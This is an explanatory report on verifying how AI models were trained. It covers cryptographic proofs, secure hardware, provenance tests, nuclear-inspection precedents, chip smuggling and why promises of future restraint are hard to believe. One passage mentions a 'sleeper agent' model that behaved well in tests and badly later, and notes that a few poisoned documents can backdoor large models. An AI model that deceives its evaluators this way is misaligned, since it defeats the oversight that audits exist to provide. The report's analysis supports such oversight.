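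A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. To prove how it trained a model, the developer converts the training into a large system of equations, commits to its data and weights, and generates a proof that they satisfy the equations. The verifier can check the proof in seconds or less. Both sides have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not each other's hardware. However, the equations usually reveal the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the public part of the proof encodes the procedure, which is often a trade secret.

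Proofs are slow because they have to account for every intermediate value, using a form of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips weren't built for. Early systems handled only small networks. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for deep learning. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes Kaizen, a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

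Researchers have since reached larger models by proving only fine-tuning with LoRA, a light method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove one fine-tuning step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds a step and verification times under a fifth of a second. If proving a full training run also took 1,000 times as long as the run, proving the 90-day run in the example would take the same chips almost 250 years.

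One way around this is to prove something about the finished model instead of its training. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the parts of the calculation the researchers tested took 131 seconds to prove. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted, because the proof doesn't cover the training. The proof could therefore confirm a claim about a model's test score, but not about its training data or training compute.

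Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose verifying real training runs by checking samples of the computation. The developer's chips hash selected intermediate results at every step and publish the hashes. The auditor later picks a step, the developer repeats it, and a proof shows that randomly chosen entries in the results are correct. If the proof covers 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of all entries is about 1 in 10^20. Devices on the network cables separately hash the data passing between machines, because a developer could otherwise publish hashes for a run that never took place.

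For a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1's 405-billion-parameter model, they estimate the total overhead at 2–10%. They measured the slowdown from determinism on the much smaller Llama model, but most of the other costs are estimates. They think a usable prototype is about three years away. The riskiest unsolved problem is proving the backward pass, the part of each step that calculates how to adjust the weights, for even a million parameters. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, and frontier developers increasingly rely on both.

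Checking only total compute would be cheaper than checking the whole training procedure. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, half of the training steps would use data not covered by its published hash, and seven random checks would catch this 99% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proofs for a claim about compute would cost $15,000–25,000, compared with $7–14 million for broad checks of the procedure.

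Their design also lets a developer publish a compute cap before training and include a running total in every proof. Once the total passes the cap, the developer can no longer generate a valid proof. But the developer can still keep training without proofs, so the cap enforces a promise about the future only if somebody notices the extra training or refuses to accept a model without a complete set of proofs.

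### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can provide evidence of how a model was trained without anyone repeating the training run. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and the startup Mithril Security released a prototype called AICert. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers (Aguirre and Millet, 2024, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*). When the server starts, the chip records hashes of the firmware and main system files, so any change to them can be detected. AICert then links the hashes of the training code and data to the hash of the finished weights in a signed certificate. Anyone with the data can check it against the certificate.

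The prototype worked only for fine-tuning, on Microsoft's Azure cloud and with publicly available data. No outside party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet planned to use GPUs with Confidential Computing next, a feature that the UK AI Security Institute's more recent pilot relied on.

Attestation requires few resources and can cover every step, which makes it attractive for ordinary regulation. But the verifier has to trust the chip's maker and believe that nobody has broken into the chip. Su and colleagues point to recent attacks on AI workloads running in secure hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments or even the vendors' own governments. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach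 data centres.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

A company may say that it trained a model from scratch when it started from a competitor's. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues test for this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) by comparing two models' weights. Training normally starts from random numbers, so the weights of separately trained models would not be expected to match in detail, whereas a fine-tuned copy keeps much of the original model's structure.

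*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use a model's outputs to test whether it descends from another model. Developers shuffle their training data, and a model keeps a faint trace of the order because it remembers text it saw later in training a little better. If a rival's model shows the same trace, it probably descends from the first developer's model. The accusing developer needs a record of its own shuffle but no cooperation from the rival.

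A clear match is strong evidence of copying, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence against it, because the parent could be a private model that the auditor has never seen. A company could also train a new model on a competitor's answers, and the two models' weights need not resemble each other.

### How the methods compare

The older methods appear here mainly as history. Costs are not directly comparable, because the tests used different models and hardware.

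| Method | What it can show | What the verifier must trust | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (2021) | Sampled steps roughly reproduce the logged weights | That nobody exploited the tolerance | Storing checkpoints and replaying a sample | Superseded; a 2026 variant reached 500,000 parameters |
| Replay with calibrated limits (2026) | Fine-tuning followed the customer's instructions | Honest calibration and most of a committee | 14.3% more computation | Qwen3, fine-tuning only |
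| Signed record of every step (2026) | Which data the model trained on | A scrambled program on the developer's computer | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion parameters |
| Proof of training data (2023) | The model saw the declared data | That there was no extra data | Running the model on samples | About 100 million parameters in a 2026 comparison |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (2025–26) | A LoRA step was correct | The cryptography | About 1,000 times the step | 13 billion parameters |
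| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result (2026) | The model's score on the auditor's text | The cryptography | 131 seconds for the parts tested | 13 billion parameters |
| Sampled zero-knowledge proofs (2026) | A full run followed its committed plan | The cryptography and the network devices | 2–10% of the training budget (estimate) | None; design only |
| Hardware attestation (2024) | Particular code and data produced the weights | The chip's maker and its security | Low | A fine-tuning demonstration |
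| Tests of derivation (2025) | One model descends from another | That the suspected parent is available | Low | Published language models |

Nobody has publicly used any of these methods to verify the full training of a frontier model. The largest complete training system in the table worked on a model with about 2 billion parameters, while the larger of the first two Apertus models has 70 billion. Replay still looks closest to practical use, because DeepSeek has already made large-scale training deterministic and the remaining drawbacks are mostly storage and a modest slowdown.

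### Models trained without preparation

Most of the stronger methods need something produced at the time of training, such as a hash, a signature or a checkpoint, and a security chip can't create the signature after the run has ended.

A developer that kept good records can still give them to an auditor after training. For instance, anyone can take two neighbouring Apertus checkpoints and try to repeat the training between them. If the developer used deterministic software and the replay matches exactly, the evidence is strong even without hashes recorded during training, because it would be extremely hard to invent different data that led to exactly the same weights. If the replay matches only approximately, the auditor still has to judge whether the difference comes from rounding or forgery. If the developer deleted its intermediate checkpoints, the auditor would have to replay the whole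 run.

The auditor can then test whether the model has memorized data on the declared list, or whether it resembles another known model. These checks can expose some lies but can't confirm a complete training history. Hashing the old records now can't show that they were genuine.

This makes early preparation valuable even where no law yet requires an audit. Publishing a hash takes almost no time or money and reveals no secrets. A developer that publishes hashes and keeps the matching records can decide later whether to let anyone see them. Without those hashes and records, it may be unable to prove a true account of how it trained its model.

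### What a perfect audit leaves out

Even if an audit proves beyond doubt that the declared code and data produced a particular model, the data could still be harmful. Aguirre and Millet say that their prototype doesn't address poisoned datasets. Replaying the training wouldn't either, because it would reproduce the poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* (2025) that an attacker doesn't need many more bad documents to poison a larger model. A handful could go unnoticed in an honestly declared dataset of billions.

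An auditor who knows how a model was trained still doesn't know how it will behave. Aguirre and Millet cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved well during tests and badly later. An auditor with a complete training transcript could search it for the data that taught the behaviour, but would have to recognise that data. Training can also produce bad behaviour that nobody intended.

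An auditor has to test a model to find out what it can do. Shavit notes that scaling laws, which relate a model's general performance to its size, data and compute, can't yet reliably predict particular abilities. A verified transcript can establish that the model under test is the one the developer described, and a zero-knowledge proof can establish its score, but neither ensures that the test is a good one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage, so many important properties could remain impossible to verify even with perfect security. If a model fails to explain how to make a biological weapon, it may lack the knowledge, or the auditor may not have found the right way to ask.

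## Undeclared training runs and missing records

An auditor can replay the training of a declared model perfectly and still learn nothing about a second model that the company never mentioned. This is the most serious objection to the idea that past training is easy to audit.

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything is true, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Baker and colleagues explain that to check whether a declaration about AI work is complete, a verifier must account for the use of every known data centre and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large collection of chips scattered across many sites.

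Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by examining what it describes. To check that it is complete, they have to search for omissions that may not exist, and finding nothing is good evidence only if the search would probably have found them. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has carried out a secret training run. If a search that would catch such a run half the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to 11%. If the search would catch it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. In practice, the verifier rarely knows how likely its search was to find a secret run.

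### South Africa, North Korea and Iraq

South Africa secretly built seven nuclear explosive devices and had dismantled them by 1991, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) by Kelley, an inspector who worked in South Africa, Iraq and Libya. In September 1991 the country agreed to open its nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), without disclosing that it had ever built weapons. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that South Africa's list of nuclear material and facilities was complete.

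The inspectors were lucky that many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, because the agreement required South Africa to keep them for only five years. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the team compared the uranium entering and leaving the enrichment plants with operating logs and electricity use, and analysed samples of the uranium. The totals for uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, did not quite balance, possibly because the plants had never carefully measured their depleted uranium, which had little financial value. But the other records for the plant that made highly enriched uranium agreed with one another and with its declared output over 15 years. In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

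On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. The inventory could still have been complete, because South Africa had taken the uranium out of the weapons before the inspectors counted it. But the agency's published report on 15 years of production had not mentioned a weapons programme. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three current and former agency officials, later wrote that the announcement complicated their task. South Africa had destroyed most of the weapons records, so a few specialists had to piece together the history with the government's help.

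In its first declaration to the IAEA, on 4 May 1992, North Korea said that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, all in one operation in 1990. *North Korean plutonium production*, an article in *Science & Global Security*, notes that this is too little for even a crude bomb. Inspectors then sampled the plutonium and the waste left from separating it. If both had come from the same operation, their chemistry should have matched, but the IAEA found them inconsistent with each other and with the declared history of the fuel. Separated plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, so the amount of americium shows when the plutonium was separated. The agency came to believe that North Korea had separated plutonium three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

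The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. Press reports at the time put the agency's minimum estimate at 148 grams, but the undeclared amount could have been from a few grams to several kilograms. In 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection, a power that Kelley says it has hardly ever tried to use. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

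Iraq had the opposite problem. It couldn't prove a claim that was largely true. After losing the 1991 Gulf War, it secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons without inspectors present or adequate records. It later declared that it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it in the summer of 1991. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that Iraq had provided no convincing evidence of this. He also reported that Iraq had not accounted for 6,500 chemical bombs. The United States and its allies invaded two months later. In 2004 the US-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

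The nuclear inspections in Iraq went better. Kelley writes that by 2003 the IAEA had a large standing team and extensive Iraqi cooperation, and could thoroughly document that no nuclear programme remained. Inspectors can therefore verify an absence, but in Iraq this took years of intrusive inspections in a defeated country and did not prevent the war.

If an AI developer keeps its records and cooperates, auditors can reconstruct most of what it did, though they may miss something important that it doesn't mention. If it lies, auditors may catch the lie without learning what it hid. If it deletes its old checkpoints and logs in good faith, it may be unable to disprove a rival's claim that it did a secret training run.

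### Nuclear archaeology

Inspectors can estimate how much plutonium a reactor has produced even when its operator's records are missing or false. This method, called nuclear archaeology, works best on reactors that contain graphite.

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Some of the neutrons also hit the surrounding graphite, which contains traces of boron. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons much more readily than boron-11, so the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls as the reactor runs. Inspectors drill small samples of graphite from different parts of the core and measure this ratio. They can then work out how many neutrons passed through each part, and use a computer model of the reactor to estimate total plutonium production.

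Specialists usually quote an error of a few per cent for estimates of how much plutonium a graphite reactor has made. If a reactor has made 100 kilograms, a 5% error is 5 kilograms, roughly enough for one warhead. For a country that has made 100 tonnes, the same error is 5 tonnes, enough for hundreds of warheads. The method also works only on reactors that inspectors know about and can enter. Researchers have calculated what boron ratios to expect in North Korea's reactor, but North Korea would have to let inspectors drill into the core to check them.

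### What AI training leaves behind

A GPU contains no record as dependable as the graphite. It loses the contents of its working memory when the power goes off, and its owner can delete the logs. A verifier looking for past training therefore has to rely mostly on evidence from outside the chip. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes most of the traces below and some ways to hide them.

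| Trace | What it might reveal | How someone could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and customs records | Chips missing from any declaration | Shell companies, older chips or domestic manufacturing |
| Electricity use | A large load with no declared purpose | Putting the data centre inside a power plant |
| Satellite and infrared images | Buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat | Building underground or pumping heat into a lake |
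| Staff testimony | Projects missing from the company's records | Using a small, loyal team |
| Model weights | The type of chip used to start training | Never releasing the model |

Most of these traces show that someone could have trained a model, but not whether they did. A warehouse of chips could be serving customers instead of training a model, and a power meter outside the building can't distinguish the two. In a reactor, by contrast, the process that changes the graphite also makes the plutonium, so the changes in the graphite are evidence that plutonium was made.

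Staff can say what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, though they might fail if the people involved are few and loyal. Financial regulators already pay for inside information. In one case cited by Wasil and colleagues, three whistleblowers revealed in 2016 that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. Such rewards might work less well against a government concealing a national project, because it could threaten its staff with much more than the loss of a job.

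The weights are the closest equivalent to the graphite, because evidence of how training began can survive in them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a way to recover some of this evidence. A model's weights usually start as random numbers generated on a GPU, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the GPU has. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 cores, depending on the version. The investigators recovered faint traces of the starting numbers from published models, then searched about 6 trillion combinations of random seeds and layouts for a match.

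Six models from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, matched Blackwell chips, which companies need a US licence to export to China. The best matches were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above random variation, compared with about 8 for the strongest match expected by chance. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

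This is very strong evidence about which chips generated the starting weights, but weaker evidence about which chips did the training, since a developer could switch hardware after the first step. It also can't show where the chips were, and so can't show whether anyone broke the law, because Chinese companies can generally rent Nvidia chips abroad legally. An auditor could still use the method to test a company's declaration. If the company declared that it had trained a model from scratch on older chips but the weights matched Blackwell, it would have to explain the difference. If a company keeps a model secret, the auditor has no weights to examine.

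### Missing chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The smuggling that followed shows how well outsiders can count hardware that others want to hide.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90% confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a difference large enough for 26 of the 50,000-chip clusters in the earlier example.

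The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI counted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in criminal charges and press investigations. Some of the allegations may be wrong, and some of the chips may never have reached China. If all the allegations were right, the total would be about 375,000 if investigators had detected 80% of the smuggling, and 3 million if they had detected 10%. Epoch AI considers any detection rate in this range plausible.

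It also made a separate estimate from the market inside China, multiplying the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The central figures were 530,000 for the first method and 700,000 for the second. Their similarity is reassuring, though the methods are not fully independent because they share some cases. Earlier estimates are broadly consistent. Researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' figures implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but the researchers considered those figures patchy and probably unreliable.

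Customs records provide another check, because two countries should record the same shipment. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. As with North Korea's plutonium, neither record alone would have revealed the discrepancy. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combines trade data with Chinese government documents and company records to trace three likely routes for restricted chips, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

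Even a single case is hard to settle. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could find only about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but didn't say how many it had found there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

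On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the US Senate Banking Committee. Huang had long denied that the company's chips were being smuggled into China, but now said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling. Huang also said that Nvidia had learned sometime after 2024 that Megaspeed didn't want Nvidia to examine some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

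The testimony is useful evidence that smuggling happens, since Huang had good reason not to admit it, but it is little help in estimating how much. He told the senators that Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. In a private interview with House committees two days earlier, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). A verifier can't build an inventory from those answers, even if they are honest.

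This doesn't show that anyone used the missing chips for a secret training run. Many are probably used to serve customers, and they may belong to hundreds of owners. The smugglers were hiding them from the US government, not necessarily from China's, and Epoch AI notes that reselling the chips inside China is legal. If China joined an agreement and wanted to comply, it could probably count the chips much more accurately than foreign researchers can. But it would also already have a large supply of chips that nobody else could locate if it wanted to cheat.

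### Could anyone hide a large training run?

People often reply that the training runs that matter are too big to hide, which is persuasive for the very largest. By the power formula used earlier, a data centre with 1.5 million H100s would draw about 2 gigawatts, and its building, cooling equipment and power lines would be hard to conceal. A shortage of power in one country can also suggest that servers have gone elsewhere. Grunewald points out that in one smuggling case, a firm in Bangkok reportedly received servers that would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. It is therefore unlikely that all the servers stayed in Thailand.

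Smaller runs are much easier to hide. The 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example draws about 69 megawatts. Spread over ten sites, it would draw about 7 megawatts at each, which an ordinary factory or commercial data centre could use. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training, which connects chips in different places, could let many sites of around 5,000 chips share a large run. They expect cheats would choose this approach if an agreement banned large runs, even if open projects still preferred a few big data centres. Governments might therefore have to monitor fairly small sites.

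Some competitive models need far fewer than 50,000 chips. Unemployment Labs estimates that the Chinese models it linked to Blackwell each took about 500 to 3,000 chips for two to three months, assuming that the same chips were used from the start of training to the end. At roughly 1,000 watts per chip, plus about as much again for the rest of the servers and the cooling, 3,000 chips would draw about 6 megawatts. Epoch AI's conversions imply that one B200, a common Blackwell chip, has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so 3,000 chips would be only about 1% of Epoch's central estimate for smuggled computing power.

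Training methods also keep improving. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could match the result of the 50,000-chip run with about 5,600 chips after two years. A limit based on today's visible projects could soon miss equally capable models.

A developer who hides the final training run must also hide the experiments that come before it, which usually take many times as much compute and require researchers who know how to do the work. Splitting the run among several sites adds network traffic and means more people know about it. Afterwards, the developer needs chips to run the model, and using it widely could reveal that it exists. Each of these creates another chance of discovery, and the verifier needs only one good lead.

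The evidence can also improve with time. Epoch AI argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can also uncover earlier deals. A secret training run could similarly be discovered later, if an employee leaves the company or a court obtains its emails. But that might be years after the run, when the developer has already gained whatever advantage it wanted.

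A government with good intelligence could probably rule out a secret project on the scale of the world's largest data centres. It should be much less confident that it has ruled out a training run on several thousand chips, especially in a country where it doesn't know how many chips there are.

### Why monitored years may be easier to verify

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would first use declarations and site visits to locate existing chips. Cameras or on-chip security features would then show whether any had moved, and monitors at the factories would record new chips as they were made. This continuous record would replace much of the guesswork in the smuggling estimates.

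The initial count would be the weakest part, because it would miss chips hidden before monitoring began, and inspectors might never find them. But these chips would make up a shrinking share of the total. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at that rate and inspectors tracked every new chip, the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would fall from about 3% of the total to 0.5% in two years. They would still be enough for thirteen 50,000-chip clusters, and better training methods would let their owners do more with them, although some of the chips would fail or become too expensive to run.

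Monitoring changes the comparison between auditing the past and binding the future. If it began in January 2027, inspectors could know more by the end of that year about training in 2027 than they would ever know about training in 2025. Whether a year had been monitored could matter more than how long ago it was. But in January the inspectors would still have only a promise that monitoring would continue. If a government removed their cameras in June, they would have to guess what training took place during the rest of the year.

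Preserving records before anyone agrees on inspections would also help. Kelley's first lesson from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said at the December hearing that he would demand that Nvidia keep every relevant document, however tangential. AI developers could start keeping their purchase records, job logs and power bills now, including those for projects they abandon, because they can't be sure which ones they will need to answer an accusation years later.

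## Why promises of future restraint are hard to believe

Take again the company that promises in December 2026 to carry out no training run above 10^26 FLOP during 2027. The case for doubting the promise goes like this:

1. The company has not yet kept or broken the promise, so there is no evidence of what it will do.
2. Its interests may change before the year is over.
3. The gain from breaking the promise may grow.
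4. So even if the company means what it says today, its sincerity is weak evidence of how it will behave.

Economists and political scientists worked out most of this argument long before anyone wanted to limit AI. Their work mostly supports the conclusion that promises of future restraint are hard to believe. But they also found that a promiser can sometimes offer good evidence that it will keep its promise, and that a promise can fail even when nobody's interests change.

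### What a promiser can prove

Schelling (1956) observes in *An Essay on Bargaining* that it is easier to prove something true than something false. People can prove their income with accounts audited by a reputable firm, while someone lying about their income may have nothing as convincing to show. Audits of past training have the same advantage, but promises about future training don't.

Schelling's solution is to change one's own incentives and then prove the change. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that $16,000 is the limit. Saying so isn't enough, but the buyer could make a binding bet with a third party that loses them $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. The seller can check the bet by reading the contract before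 the sale.

An AI company could sign a contract that made it lose money if it broke its promise. That would be real evidence that it will keep the promise, though only as good as the contract. Schelling describes a house buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price, and points out that the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. A penalty for breaking a pause has the same flaw if whoever holds the money might agree to give it back.

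The ability to make a binding promise is valuable to the promiser. Companies benefit from their legal right to be sued, because without it few people would lend them money or sign contracts with them. Schelling contrasts this with a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner. Both would be better off if the prisoner could make a binding promise not to inform on the kidnapper, but neither can find a way to make it binding. The prisoner might resort to confessing something the kidnapper could use as blackmail. Two rival governments that want to slow AI development are more like the kidnapper and the prisoner than like two companies, because no court can force either government to keep its word.

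### Plans that stop being attractive

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that people can break a promise even though their aims have not changed.

Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are there, a government that cares about its citizens will find it best to protect them. So people build on the flood plain anyway, and the government then builds the dams.

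Patents create a similar temptation. A government wants to promise inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage their work, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could use it. Deciding after each invention whether to protect it would discourage inventors, so governments set the length of a patent in advance.

Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. In their model, unemployment depends on the gap between the inflation people expect and the inflation they get:

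unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Suppose λ is 0.5, so each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. If people expect 2% inflation, a government that produces 4% lowers unemployment by one point. But once people learn to expect 4%, the government has higher inflation and no lower unemployment. It would have done better under a rule that kept prices stable and left it no choice.

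A pause in AI development could go wrong in the same way. One government promises to stop training so that its rival will stop too. Once the rival has cancelled its data centres and moved its researchers to other projects, the first government might still keep its promise because it fears an accident or expects inspectors to catch a violation. But it no longer needs to persuade the rival to stop, and it now faces a weaker competitor.

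Aims also change. Companies replace their chief executives, voters replace governments, and investors ask for a return on their money. Anthropic has already dropped an earlier commitment to pause. A promise about AI may therefore be broken because aims have changed, or because breaking it is tempting even when they haven't.

### When the promiser grows stronger

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when a negotiated deal would spare both sides the losses of war. One of Fearon's answers is that a state growing stronger cannot bind itself to refrain from using its future strength. This holds even if both states know each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change.

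*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) has a version that is easy to work through with numbers. Suppose two states, A and B, share territory that produces 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy 20% of that income, and the winner would take the rest. A has a 40% chance of winning today and will have a 70% chance next year.

If B fights now, it expects 60% of the remaining 80, or 48 a year. If it waits, A will insist on at least what it could expect from fighting, which is 70% of 80, or 56 a year. That leaves B at most 44, so B attacks now if it cares mainly about the long run. Yet both states would have preferred 50 a year each to war. A may offer this deal sincerely, but B knows that A could demand 56 next year.

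If A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 60%, A would demand 48 and leave 52 for B, so B would have no reason to attack. Let Δ be the rise in A's chance of winning and d the share of income that war destroys. For patient states, the condition for war is:

Δ × (1 − d) > d

When d is 20%, B attacks if A's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power also explain some wars that begin with a first strike or a dispute over strategic territory. Speed matters because a state can make up for a gradual shift with a series of concessions, but a sudden shift may require more than it can credibly offer.

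In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not convincingly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence. How far the comparison holds depends on how much and how quickly AI would shift military power.

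### When cheating pays

A simple model shows what it takes to make a promise worth keeping. Let G be the gain from cheating, p the chance of detection and S the penalty. A party that cares only about its own gains and losses complies if:

G < p × S

| Gain (G) | Chance of detection (p) | Penalty (S) | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 150 | 75 | Cheats |
| 100 | 0.8 | 150 | 120 | Complies |
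| 300 | 0.8 | 150 | 120 | Cheats |
| 300 | 1.0 | 150 | 150 | Cheats |

With a gain of 100, the chance of detection has to exceed two-thirds to make cheating unprofitable. Better auditing can achieve that. Shavit calculates that 60 inspections a year would catch a large run 90% of the time, which would be more than enough. But if the gain rises to 300, cheating is profitable even when detection is certain. The other parties would have to more than double the penalty or reduce the gain.

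The gain from breaking an agreement could easily grow while the agreement is in force. A company might discover that its next model could do most of its research, or a government might learn that a rival has fallen behind. Scher and Thiergart note that the developer keeps most of the benefits of more capable AI, while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone. A government deciding whether to cheat may therefore count nearly all of the benefit but only part of the danger.

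Verification can reduce the gain from cheating as well as increase the chance of detection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes a large lead harder to build, so cheating is less valuable. A party that can safely hide only a small training run may decide that cheating isn't worthwhile.

Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so a government decides whether to cheat based on its own estimates. A government that wrongly thinks it can't be caught will cheat even if the inspectors are excellent. Some governments also keep promises that no longer serve their interests. The model is most useful for showing when better auditing can't solve the problem by itself.

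### Penalties that arrive too late

For AI, it matters a great deal when inspectors detect the cheating, because whoever finishes a model can copy it and keep using it after the inspectors arrive. The table does not account for this timing.

Let e be the chance that inspectors discover the run in time to stop it, and l the chance that they discover it only afterwards. If they stop the run, the cheat gains nothing and pays the penalty. If they arrive late, the cheat pays but keeps the gain. It complies if:

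(1 − e) × G < (e + l) × S

Suppose the gain from cheating is 300, the penalty is 150, and the total chance of detection is 80%. If inspectors have a 20% chance of arriving in time and a 60% chance of arriving late, the expected gain is 240 and the expected penalty is 120, so cheating is worthwhile. If the chances are 70% and 10%, the expected gain falls to 90 while the expected penalty stays at 120, so the cheat is better off complying.

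A penalty imposed after training can still deter someone who expects it, but by then the model already exists. When a large data centre can finish a frontier-sized run in days, monthly inspections would often come too late. Continuous monitoring might work if it covered the right chips and someone had the authority to switch them off.

The penalty may also shrink once a government has cheated successfully. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each choose whether to pause or secretly continue. If one breaks out before the other responds, the game ends and nobody can punish it afterwards. In the numerical example, if late detection brought no penalty, inspectors would need more than a two-thirds chance of stopping a secret training run in time to deter cheating. That assumption is deliberately severe, since a real government might still face sanctions or retaliation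 after finishing a powerful model. But it would be unwise to assume, when setting the penalty for breaking a pause, that the government that broke it will be no stronger than before.

### Making a promise costly to break

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study an even harder promise than a pause. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. Such a country might have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to prevail in every kind of contest indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that AI would necessarily provide this advantage, but a rival that feared this outcome might start a war to prevent it.

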